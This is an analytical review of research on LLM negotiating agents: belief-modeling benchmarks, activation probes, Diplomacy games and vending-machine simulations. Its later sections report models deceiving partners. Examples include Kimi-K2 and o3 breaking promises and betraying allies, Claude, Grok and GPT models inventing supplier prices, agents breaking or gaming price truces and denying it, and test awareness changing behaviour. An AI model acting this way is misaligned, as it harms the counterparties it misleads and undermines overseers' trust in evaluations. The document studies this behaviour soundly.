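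In this experiment, unlike in the car sale, both agents learned each other's values. In some of their other tests, the researchers informed only one side. When the seller makes a single offer that the buyer can only accept or reject, a seller who is told what the car or camera is worth to the buyer, while the buyer is told nothing similar, could ask for almost that much. The results roughly matched this expectation, as all ten models earned more as informed sellers than when both sides knew only whether a profitable deal existed.

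When the buyer made the single offer, nine of the ten models earned the same or less as sellers if they knew the buyer's valuation. A seller who can only accept or reject has little use for that information, and might even turn down a profitable offer after learning how much the buyer would keep. So information about a partner helps only an agent that has a move to exploit it, and a seller in a long negotiation has to create that opportunity through its offers.

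The ten models included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1, both from 2025. Their success as informed sellers suggests that newer training does not fully explain the difference from the car sale. The task was simpler, the information was exact, and the instructions were much firmer. In the trading game, for example, the prompt made the agent's own utility its only objective. It also included an instruction to calculate the partner's gain from each serious proposal and a warning not to accept an offer just because it was profitable. None of the experiments varies these factors one at a time.

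A version of the trading game with ten resources is closer in complexity to the car sale. In this version, exact values helped all ten models propose better trades, and nine of them achieved higher total gains than with rankings alone. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 64% to 80% of the maximum. With so many possible trades, detailed knowledge of the partner was apparently more useful for finding good deals than for making greedy demands. This agrees with the finding that information made car deals more efficient, but it doesn't show whether one informed agent could use the same knowledge to its own advantage in a negotiation this complex.

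Current models can still fail to act on what they have just worked out. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing offer 13 times in the 180 price negotiations where it did not know the partner's exact valuation. In 11 of these cases, it wrote in its explanation that it should reject the offer. As the buyer in one negotiation, it accepted a price of $55 for an item worth $41.40 to it, while calculating a loss of $13.60 in its explanation and concluding "reject instead". The model may have chosen its action before it finished the arithmetic. All the models also ran at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might prevent such mistakes.

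The newest models had the opposite problem in an auction, where they exploited their information too eagerly. Three buyers and three sellers each named a price once, without seeing the others' prices, and a matched pair traded only if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. When the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by valuation and the sellers by cost, Grok 4.7 achieved 97% of the possible gains and Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95%. When they knew the exact valuations and costs, the results fell to 62% and 64%.

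Suppose an item costs the seller $30 and is worth $70 to the buyer. A buyer who knows the seller's cost may bid $35, expecting the seller to accept any profit. A seller who knows the buyer's valuation may ask $65 for the same reason. Each is right about what the other would accept, but they don't trade and lose a possible joint gain of $40. Even two perfect reasoners could fail to trade, since any price between $30 and $70 would work if both expected it. To do better, the buyer has to predict what the seller will ask, which depends on what the seller expects the buyer to bid.

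## Tests of beliefs about beliefs

In an auction, a buyer may have to guess what the seller expects the buyer to bid, which is a second-order belief. A transcript can't show whether an agent forms such beliefs, because the agent could write the same words without forming them. For example, a seller that writes that it knows the buyer needs early delivery may have worked out what the buyer has in mind, or it may be repeating what the buyer wrote two messages earlier.

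Researchers can use a counterfactual probe to test whether an agent is modeling another player's beliefs. For example, they can change the agent's own payoffs while keeping the conversation the same. To score the agent's answer, they also need to know the hidden fact it is trying to infer.

### The "Mind or Message?" audit

Li and colleagues' *Mind or Message?* uses this design. It has 40 scenarios about a job offer or a supplier contract, each with five issues to negotiate. Models from two different families negotiated each scenario four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. Between runs, the models swapped seats, and the instructions either told them to describe their priorities truthfully or allowed them to misrepresent them.

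The researchers then froze the transcripts and, for each one, asked a reader model to name the negotiating partner's top priority, rank all five issues, identify the issues on which both sides wanted the same thing, and estimate the partner's reservation value. The reader did this from each side's position and in nine versions, for a total of 2,880 probes.

Li and colleagues don't name any of the models. They mention only "two model families" and the single reader, so other researchers can't tell how far the results apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

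The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, in about six turns. But only one of the 154 deals was Pareto-efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but 76.6% of deals missed it. Deals picked at random from those both sides would accept lose an average of 24.1% of the value and miss the shared outcome 75.2% of the time. The agents found some useful trades but did no better than chance at noticing a common interest.

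The reader's inferences about the partner were also weak. The reader correctly named the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its confidence was almost the same when it was right (0.54) as when it was wrong (0.52).

### The effect of the reader's own payoffs

Li and colleagues then changed one factor at a time.

| Factor changed | Partner's top priority named correctly | Difference |
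|---|---|---|
| Reader's own payoffs: same as the partner's, or reversed | 66.6% or 51.6% | 15.0 points |
| Tone of the partner's messages: assertive or accommodating | 52.5% or 47.2% | 5.3 points |
| Partner's label: senior or junior | 52.8% or 52.8% | none |

For the payoff comparison, the reader played an outsider with its own stake. Changing a negotiator's point sheet would have made that negotiator's recorded offers inconsistent with it, and the reader might have reacted to the mismatch. An outsider's payoffs carry no information about the partner, so a reader that relied on the transcript would give the same answer under both sets of payoffs.

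The 15-point difference (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1) suggests that the reader filled gaps in the evidence with its own preferences. When its payoffs matched the partner's, this habit produced right answers without any inference. An outsider with unaltered payoffs scored 53.8%, so matching payoffs raised the score more than reversed payoffs lowered it. This is probably because the two sides in these scenarios never share a top priority, so the unaltered payoffs already pointed to a wrong answer.

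Assuming that other people want what you want is sometimes reasonable, and the reader didn't know how the researchers had built the scenarios. But the result shows a risk in benchmark design. If the characters have similar preferences, a model that assumes its partner shares its own will appear to understand that partner.

The smaller effects are less clear. The tone effect has a wide interval (1.9 to 9.1 points), and Li and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The "senior" label didn't change the reader's view of what the partner wanted most, but it raised the reader's estimate of the partner's reservation value by 1.1 points out of 100. The average error, about 23 points, rose by the same amount, which implies that the estimates were nearly always too high already. A negotiator that relied on them would concede more than it had to.

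### Predicting what the partner believes

The last probe asks the reader, answering as one negotiator, say the supplier, what the customer believes the supplier's top priority is. The prediction matched the belief reported when answering as the customer 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time.

A supplier that assumed the customer could see its real priority would have matched the customer's belief only 51.2% of the time, so the reader was doing something better than that. Li and colleagues write that the agent stays accurate about the partner's belief "precisely when that belief is wrong". Their figures allow a rough check. The supplier's prediction matched its own true priority 68.8% of the time. Let x be the percentage of cases in which the prediction, the customer's belief and the truth all agree, which can't exceed 51.2. The customer was mistaken in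 the other 48.8% of cases. In those, the prediction could match the belief or the truth but not both, so

(72.5 − x) + (68.8 − x) ≤ 48.8

and x is at least 46.25. If the three percentages cover the same cases, the supplier predicted between 44% and 54% of the customer's mistaken beliefs. That is well above chance, but it is only about half.

These successes can be read as second-order modeling. The supplier knows its real priority from its point sheet but reports a different one as the customer's belief. This is like knowing that the sandwich is under the couch and saying that Sally will look for it on the table.

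The good predictions can also be read as summaries of the conversation. Suppose the supplier cares most about payment terms but has argued mainly about volume. The customer, like anyone who reads the transcript, will guess that volume matters most to the supplier. The supplier can predict that guess by checking which issue its own messages stressed, without considering the customer at all. Li and colleagues prefer this explanation because it accounts for both the agents' good predictions and their poor knowledge of what their partners wanted.

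The same reader model produced both the prediction and the belief, which makes a match even easier. Some of the 72.5% may only reflect the model's consistency when it reads the same text twice. Using a single reader also weakens the study's conclusion that negotiating a deal gives an agent no advantage over an outsider in understanding the partner. The reader scored about the same as negotiator and as outsider, but a different model had played at least one side of every negotiation.

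*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether a question about nested beliefs requires a model to track separate beliefs. For the question of what France thinks England believes about the French fleet, the method finds the latest event that settled France's own belief and the latest event that settled France's view of England's belief. The number of different events is the question's effective order. If France promised England peace and later agreed with Germany to attack, the agreement settles France's own belief and the promise settles its view of England's belief, so the effective order is 2. If both countries had watched the fleet sail, one event would settle both, and a model could answer by saying where the fleet is.

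Many published story questions fail this check. Among the hardest questions in three benchmarks, only 36.2%, 6.6% and 2.5% had an effective order as high as their wording implied. On new stories where every question passed, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92% on first-order questions to 62% on second-order ones, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 69.5% to 33%. Neither model was prompted to reason step by step. People also found these questions hard, though they had to answer from memory.

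The question in *Mind or Message?* has an effective order of 2, because the supplier's priority comes from its point sheet and the customer's view of that priority comes from the messages. But the experiment has no event that informs the customer outside the conversation. For example, the researchers could tell the supplier that the customer has seen the supplier's point sheet, without changing the transcript. A supplier that tracks the customer's belief should then answer with its true priority, while one that summarizes the messages would give the same answer as before.

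In a live game, second-order answers were worse than first-order ones, the opposite of the pattern in the audit. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) had the player who received a hint explain what it meant, and the player who gave it predict that explanation. Llama-3.1 405B scored 78 out of 100 on the explanations and 58 on the predictions. The hinting player had to predict a reaction that hadn't happened yet, whereas the reader in the audit could see the finished conversation. Another language model scored the Hanabi answers, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the audit's.

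### NegotiationToM

An earlier benchmark used negotiations between people. Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NegotiationToM*, took 395 conversations from a collection called CaSiNo, in which pairs of people play neighbors at a campsite and divide packages of food, water and firewood. Each person has a private ranking of the three. After each round, a model answers three kinds of question:

- **Desire:** how does this person rank the three items?
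- **Belief:** how does this person think the other one ranks them?
- **Intention:** which of nine aims, such as building rapport or describing a need, lies behind this message?

Five graduate students wrote the correct answers about desires and beliefs, based on what the participants had said so far. The answers about intentions came from existing labels of negotiation tactics, so "intention" here means the purpose of a message rather than a planned move.

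| | Desire | Belief | Intention (F1 score) | Beliefs right throughout a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 63.3% | 58.2% | 34.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude 2.1, reasoning step by step | 50.1% | 40.5% | 39.9% | 4.1% |
| People | 91.1% | 91.1% | 83.8% | 75.4% |

These models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The test's design still matters because it does not separate beliefs from desires well. In every round of the example that Chan and colleagues print, the question of what one person believes about the other's ranking has the same answer as the question of what the other person wants. Human scores on the two kinds of question are also identical to two decimal places. A model could apparently answer most questions about beliefs by answering the matching question about desires.

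The students also judged desires from the conversation rather than the private rankings. If someone lied convincingly about needing firewood, the lie would become the correct answer to both questions. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model follows what people say about their preferences. Chan and colleagues acknowledge another limit in that the model only observes negotiations.

*XToM* (2025) includes a version of the benchmark in several languages. Other recent work on the campsite conversations has used fairly small models. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, had models predict the partner's actual private ranking. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task scored 53.8 out of 100 for getting the whole ranking right, while a 70-billion-parameter model that was only prompted scored 37.3. This is a better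 test of inference because the answer is hidden, but it tests only inference about preferences.

### Beliefs decoded from activations

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. They usually do this with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some fact from these numbers.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral 7B stories like one in which a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. A statement about what was in the pitcher followed the story. Probes on many of the model's attention heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers could also detect, with more than 80% accuracy, whether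 Noor would believe it.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also shifted the activations of selected attention heads in the direction that stood for "the character believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while shifts in random directions made no difference. Its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. With a second model, DeepSeek 7B, accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false-belief questions and fell from 73% to 63% on true-belief ones, but the share of stories for which it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The intervention may mainly have biased that model toward answering that people are mistaken.

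Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, made a more specific prediction about how altered activations would change an answer. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. They suspected that Llama 3 70B keeps a pointer to a position, such as "the first drink mentioned", and looks up the drink's name when a question requires it, rather than carrying the name forward as it reads. They copied activations from a second story, in which the order was reversed, into the model as it answered a question about the first. If the copied part was a pointer, the answer should change to the other drink in the first story, and it did, from "coffee" to "beer". "Beer" wasn't the right answer in either story, so the researchers could not have copied the answer.

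This is good evidence that the model has a systematic way of finding what a character believes. But it could use the same lookup for many kinds of fact, much as Sahin and colleagues found that the same components handle both false beliefs and outdated photographs.

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, applied similar methods to the conversations in NegotiationToM. They had a model read a conversation, then inserted its activations into a second copy of the model, which answered questions about the participants. With Llama 3 8B, the answers about beliefs were right at most 28% of the time, so there was little information about beliefs to decode. They then trained the model's early layers until these answers improved, and had it write the next message in 100 conversations. Human raters scored from 0 to 1 how well each message took account of the partner's mental state, and the average rose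 from 0.17 to 0.49.

The training changed what the model wrote, but the training data included correct answers about the same campsite game, so the model may just have learned how people play that game. Each message also continued a conversation that two people had already finished, so nobody replied to it and no deal depended on it.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), models played games for points. The games were repeated choices between two actions, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues to find the one who doesn't know a secret word. Probes on three open-weight models decoded the models' estimates of hidden facts, such as how often an opponent chose each action or which card it held. Sobotka and colleagues call these estimates beliefs, but they are beliefs about the game, not about what the opponent believes.

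The decoded estimates influenced the models' play but did not determine it. In the two-action games, the best reply to the estimate would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time. When the researchers pushed the activations toward a different estimate, the model's choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, one model's choices moved that way no more often than chance.

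*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) altered model activations during live, multi-message negotiations to change tone. The changes affected how often the buyer apologized, thanked the seller and made indirect requests, but did not significantly affect prices or the rate of agreement. None of these experiments decoded or altered a model's view of its partner's beliefs while the model was bargaining.

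### What written reasoning reveals about an offer

Researchers without access to a model's activations often rely on the reasoning it writes before it acts, which can lead them to underestimate what the model has worked out. In four of the five comparisons by Sobotka and colleagues, the estimate decoded from the activations was more accurate than the one the model gave when asked.

Written reasoning can also leave out what determined an answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model that answered "no" to a moral question when the user had expressed an opinion and "yes" when the user had not. Its reasoning never mentioned the opinion. An opening price may likewise influence an offer without appearing in the reasoning. In the car sale that Cosentino and colleagues studied, the agents wrote about each other's priorities while the final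 price stayed close to the first one mentioned.

Cui and Lin tested directly whether a negotiator's written beliefs affect its actions. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model to begin every turn by writing a probability for each of the six ways the partner could rank food, water and firewood, and then to choose an action and write a message. These probabilities were more accurate than treating all six rankings as equally likely. Cui and Lin then replaced the probabilities with complete certainty in one ranking and let the model continue. The model changed its action on only 1.5% of turns when the inserted ranking was correct, and on 1.8% when it was wrong.

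Part of the reason is that most turns were conversation, where a different belief needn't change the action. Only 181 of the 1,054 turns involved an offer or a decision to accept. But the false belief changed the action on only 1.8% of all turns, or about 19, so even if all of these were among the 181, it changed only about a tenth of them. A version of the model that wrote no probabilities also chose its actions slightly better. Cui and Lin conclude that the model learned to report beliefs and to choose actions without basing one on the other.

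The result may not extend to models that write long chains of reasoning, since this model learned to produce short reports and actions by imitating another system. The test also replayed recorded human negotiations, so the model's actions never affected what the partner said next.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) suggests that training can make written reasoning more useful. A small model often identified what its partner wanted but was much worse at predicting what the partner would do. Requiring it to write down both before each move didn't improve its negotiating. Training it on examples from GPT-5.2 improved both its predictions and its results. But those examples also included GPT-5.2's moves, so the small model may have learned good moves without basing them on the reasoning. Researchers could test whether its next offer depends on its written prediction by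 replacing that prediction during a live negotiation, as Cui and Lin did in recorded negotiations.

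## Language models that mislead partners in Diplomacy and in markets

Cicero used separate components to plan its moves and write its messages, so a broken promise may have reflected only a mismatch between them. A general-purpose language model reads the board, writes the messages and chooses the orders without a separate planner, and it can keep private notes as it plays. Notes that contradict a promise are more direct evidence of intent than any published about Cicero, although written reasoning can leave out what determined a move.

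### Diplomacy with a private diary

Duffy and colleagues' software turns the board into text. For an Italian army in Venice, the text lists the neighboring territories, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centers that Italy doesn't control. The models negotiate for three rounds, in private or with everyone at once, and then write their orders.

Each model also keeps a diary that the other players can't see. After negotiating, it must record what the players agreed, what moves it plans and whether it intends to keep its agreements. It also rates every other player on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. According to the prompt, the model won't see the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so it must write down anything it will need. A diary entry can therefore affect the orders directly.

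To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. A game ended in 1925 if nobody had won. France scored one point for each year it survived and one for each supply center it held at the end, plus a bonus for winning early. Surviving to 1925 with 16 centers would earn 41 points.

Against weak opponents, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 at 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 39.5. Mistral-Small scored 31.1, and the weakest of the twelve listed models scored 29.4. The top six were within about three points of each other, roughly the margin of error on each score, so their order means little.

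### How often the models kept their promises

Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify France's promises in eight games per model, and then to check whether France's next orders kept them. Of four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises (35.2%) and Kimi-K2 the largest (51.2%).

| What France promised | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
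| To stay out of a conflict | 10.4% broken | 23.2% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Not to attack, or to protect | 18.9% | 28.7% | 34.1% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 78.1% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| To support a unit or position | 65.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% | 71.8% |

All four models broke promises of joint attacks and support far more often than promises of peace. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had some understanding of how keeping a promise could hurt their strategy, and broke the promises that would have limited their freedom most.

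A more mundane explanation is that support orders are hard to write. A model can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, but keeping a promise of support requires an exact order. The prompt listed the supports available for France's own units, but the model had to work out how to support other powers' units. Even in the simpler parts of the game, the models made many mistakes, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders. A model could easily promise support and intend to give it, but fail to write the correct order.

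Broken promises of peace are better evidence of betrayal than broken promises of joint attacks. Kimi-K2 broke promises of peace about two and a half to three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the two models broke promises of joint attacks at almost the same rate. Clumsiness can't easily explain such a large difference in how often the models attacked neighbors they had promised to leave alone.

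The individual percentages are rough, though. GPT-4o counted phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as possible commitments, and it checked only the orders that came next, so it could mark a promise about a later year as broken. When the researchers ran it at three settings on 50 messages, the results agreed 84% of the time, but the agreement statistic they report implies that chance alone would have produced 68%. The rates also can't be compared with Cicero's figure of about 1%, because that was a share of all messages rather than of promises.

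### What Kimi-K2 wrote before attacking Italy

In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In the fall of 1906, France told Italy to pull its armies back from Tyrolia and Venice. If Italy obeyed, France said it would move an army into Tuscany, on Italy's coast, and discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps. Italy did everything France asked. In the spring of 1908, the French army in Tuscany attacked Rome.

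Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that the army was "positioned to threaten Italy", that taking Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings, and that a nearby fleet could support the move. The attack was therefore deliberate. But the entry dates from 1908, so it doesn't show that the offer was already a trick in 1906.

In the entry, Kimi-K2 also left out what Italy expected and wrote only about where the units stood. Italy's trust helped the attack, since Italy had moved its armies out of the way, but a player who had never thought about that trust could have written the same entry.

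In another game, Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, gave way to o3's Russia, which demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 could still have defended itself, but it agreed, and o3 went on to attack Ankara as well. When Kimi-K2 had one fleet left, o3 asked it to disband the fleet in return for an honorable exit and a promise that it would be "not pestered in any future games". Kimi-K2 accepted and passed on some intelligence about Italy.

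o3 presumably had no way to keep this promise, because nothing carries over from one game to the next. It may have known that, or it may have copied the way people talk over a board game, as Cicero seems to have done with its invented phone call. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. However, the two games differed in country and position as well as opponent, so they can't tell us which difference mattered.

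### Lies that the researchers asked for

Duffy and colleagues also tested which kinds of message win over a hostile player. They set up a Diplomacy game at the in-game year 1920, with all six other powers rating Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve those ratings, using an assigned method: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, or an appeal to empathy or fairness. Mistral-Small played the other six powers, and the researchers ran 20 trials of each method with each model that played Turkey.

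Lies improved the rating in 11% of attempts. Apologies also worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had very little effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1-mini was barely persuasive.

The result shows that several models could lie effectively when told to, and that Mistral-Small was easier to persuade with a false story or a show of regret than with an argument. Because the prompt ordered the lying, the result can't show that a model would choose to lie. The researchers also relied on a label that Mistral-Small wrote after the conversation, and didn't check whether it would then have stopped attacking Turkey.

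### The public games of June 2025

In June 2025 the media company Every streamed the dozens of Diplomacy games that made this software known, some lasting 36 hours. Nobody told the models to lie in these games. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, which played seven at a time and could each send up to five messages per negotiation phase.

Every (2025) describes o3 as the most skilled deceiver. In one game, o3 played Italy and told Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they were allies, while arranging Germany's downfall. It kept telling different players different stories for more than 40 game years. In another episode, it led a coalition to stop Germany from winning, secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then won. The Claude models, including Claude Opus 4, preferred peace even when that meant losing.

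The organizers picked these highlights from dozens of games. The newsletter doesn't quote o3's diary, so we can't tell whether o3 planned the betrayals from the start. Protecting Germany could also have been ordinary tactics, since a player who wants to win doesn't want a rival to absorb the leader's territory. Telling each player a different story requires keeping track of who has heard what, but o3 could get much of that from its own notes, without working out what anyone believed.

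Research by Duffy and colleagues gives some support to the account of Claude. They found that as models gained supply centers, all except Claude Opus 4 rated the other players as more and more hostile.

### Negotiation can make a strong player weaker

A model that is good at manipulating others should do better when it can talk to them. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several models in Diplomacy games with and without negotiation. The table gives results from the setting with four language-model agents.

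| Model | Supply centers without negotiation | Supply centers with negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 |

Negotiation hurt the two models that planned best, o1 and o1-preview, the most. Yao and colleagues think the conversation disrupted their reasoning. That doesn't fit well with o1's attacks, which succeeded 83% of the time with negotiation and only 44% without it. Disrupted reasoning should have made them less successful. It seems more likely that o1 attacked less often and chose safer targets. Its messages favored peace over conflict by about nine to one, more than any other model's.

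Duffy and colleagues saw something similar with o3. When nobody could send messages, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. With messages, the gap shrank to 0.65, which could easily be chance. Other players continued to rate o3 fairly well even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that these good relations made o3 less likely to take its allies' territory. This is hard to reconcile with o3's ruthless play in the public games, which is a good reason not to judge how a model generally behaves from a few striking games.

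Yao and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 1,864 messages for signs of perspective-taking, such as references to another player's intentions. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest and DeepSeek-R1 lowest, although DeepSeek-R1 played much better. o1 had the most success getting its proposals accepted but still lost seven supply centers. These models are all old now, but the results are a reason not to treat a model's talk about other players' minds as evidence that it uses perspective-taking to play.

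### False quotes to suppliers

Diplomacy players expect some lying, but a wholesaler answering an email may not. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a year to make money. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores the model by its final bank balance, and the prompt tells the model to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance. The model has to find suppliers and haggle by email with them, some of whom are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

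The simulation records every price the model has paid or received, so researchers can check the model's claims against the facts. This is an advantage over Diplomacy as a test of lying.

Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, invented competing offers. In emails that Inc. quotes, it promised a supplier all its business, got a discount, and then replied that other distributors were charging only $0.50 to $0.80 for chips. According to Andon Labs, no distributor had quoted those prices. Claude World describes another email in which Opus 4.6 claimed to be a loyal customer who bought only from that supplier. The supplier cut its prices by 40%. Opus 4.6 had ordered from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier.

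Language models often misremember numbers, so a false price isn't necessarily a lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model still had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it deliberately made up the figure.

The clearest case under that rule comes from Claude Opus 5.5. On day 200, it was about to write to a new supplier. It reasoned that its old distributor's prices had been about 1.2 times a benchmark price, and it decided to aim for 0.95 times the benchmark. That works out at

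0.95 / 1.2 ≈ 0.79

of what it had really paid. A can of Coca-Cola that had cost about $1.20 became $0.95. There is nothing dishonest about asking for that price. But Opus 5.5 told the supplier that these were roughly the prices its previous distributor had charged "for months", when it had bought from that distributor for about three weeks.

An innocent mistake about the prices is unlikely, because the recorded reasoning shows that Opus 5.5 had just calculated them. It is less clear whether Opus 5.5 made a mistake in a different run. On day 6, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00. The real price was only 13 steps back in its record. However, it had asked its first supplier for a price of $1.00 and been refused, so it might have confused the price it requested with the price it was paying. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

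Grok 4.7 made a similar claim. It asked a wholesaler who charged $2.55 to match $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that the wholesaler's price was $2.45. GPT-6 Sol also cited a false quote from its current supplier, the first time Andon Labs had seen a GPT model lie to suppliers.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found |
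| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

Individual lies did bring prices down, but the model that earned the most didn't lie at all, so a model evidently doesn't need to lie to run the business well.

### Truces between rival sellers

In another version of the simulation, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a round from July 2026 with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each model used a human name and knew the others were AI models, but not which ones. They could complain to a "management" address, which acknowledged every report but acted on none.

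All three were buying drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed. It immediately cut its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused it of manipulation but decided not to report it because it considered the move competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to management and asked for a penalty.

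Undercutting by one cent makes sense only if the rivals stay at $2.15, so GPT-5.6 Sol probably expected them to keep the agreement. Like the contract-breaking Diplomacy agents, it could have expected this without considering whether they trusted it. How quickly it cut its price suggests that it never meant to keep its word, but knowing for sure would require its reasoning from before the proposal.

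TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. At one point Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later moved toward similar arrangements. Futurism reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, steered its rivals to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later.

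Anthropic described Opus 5 much more favorably. According to TechFeed, the company announced in late July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both accounts could be accurate, since a model may be more honest than its predecessors on average and still lie a good deal in a long contest for money, which is a small and unusual part of its use.

A model that is honest with one kind of partner may still lie to another. Opus 5.5 considered colluding with rivals about thirty times and refused each time, but kept lying to suppliers. One possible reason is that training text and safety training discourage price-fixing more clearly than bluffing by buyers.

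### Whether bluffing should count

The rules of Diplomacy allow false promises, and a model that never made one would be giving up a legitimate strategy. The public games are therefore poor evidence that o3 is dishonest in general.

The same defense is weaker for the vending machines. It may cover a buyer who misstates the most it would pay, like Thomas Carson's hardened negotiators, but Opus 5.5 misstated what it had already paid, and a supplier has more reason to take a claim about the past seriously.

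### Whether the models were playing a part

A model trained on thousands of spy novels and business thrillers may write like a schemer because its situation resembles a scene from one. Some of the Diplomacy games seem to fit this explanation. According to Every, DeepSeek R1 changed its personality depending on which country it played, and it opened one game by telling another player, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight."

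The vending models also had reasons to doubt that anyone would be hurt. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that a model can more easily justify misconduct if it thinks its actions don't affect real people. If so, these experiments may overstate how often the same model would lie to a real wholesaler.

But suspecting a simulation doesn't always make a model behave worse. Opus 4.8 turned down a price agreement because it was "risky and probably against the rules", apparently out of concern that it might be penalized in the simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused collusion because ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Only Sonnet 4.5's reason would still apply if the model were sure it wouldn't be penalized.

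Claude Fable 5.2 even recalled details of the paper describing the benchmark, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a setup and customers' complaints as test questions. These suspicions seem to have made it trade timidly rather than ruthlessly. It placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly.

Anthropic has measured how often awareness of being tested affects its models' choices. In automated safety audits, Mythos 5.2, the sister version of Fable 5.2, treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, so we don't know which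 way to correct the results.

In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the researcher Henry Shevlin says he thinks models are less likely to lie to ordinary users, because developers train and test them further before release. A direct test would be to check whether models give false price quotes to human suppliers. This is possible in principle, since Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines whose AI managers choose their own suppliers.

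Whether a model is role-playing matters a great deal for predicting what it will do at work, but much less for judging whether it represents its partner's beliefs. An actor playing a con artist in an improvised scene still has to remember what the victim has been told.

### Whether the prompt invited the lies

The prompts encouraged ruthless play. Duffy and colleagues gave each model the goal of "world domination" and told it to expand aggressively. They also asked it to record whether it intended to keep its agreements, which hints that breaking them is an option. Such wording changes how models play. When Mistral-Small was given a more aggressive prompt, which included a warning that holding still never wins, the share of its orders that left a unit in place fell from 58.9% to 24.1%.

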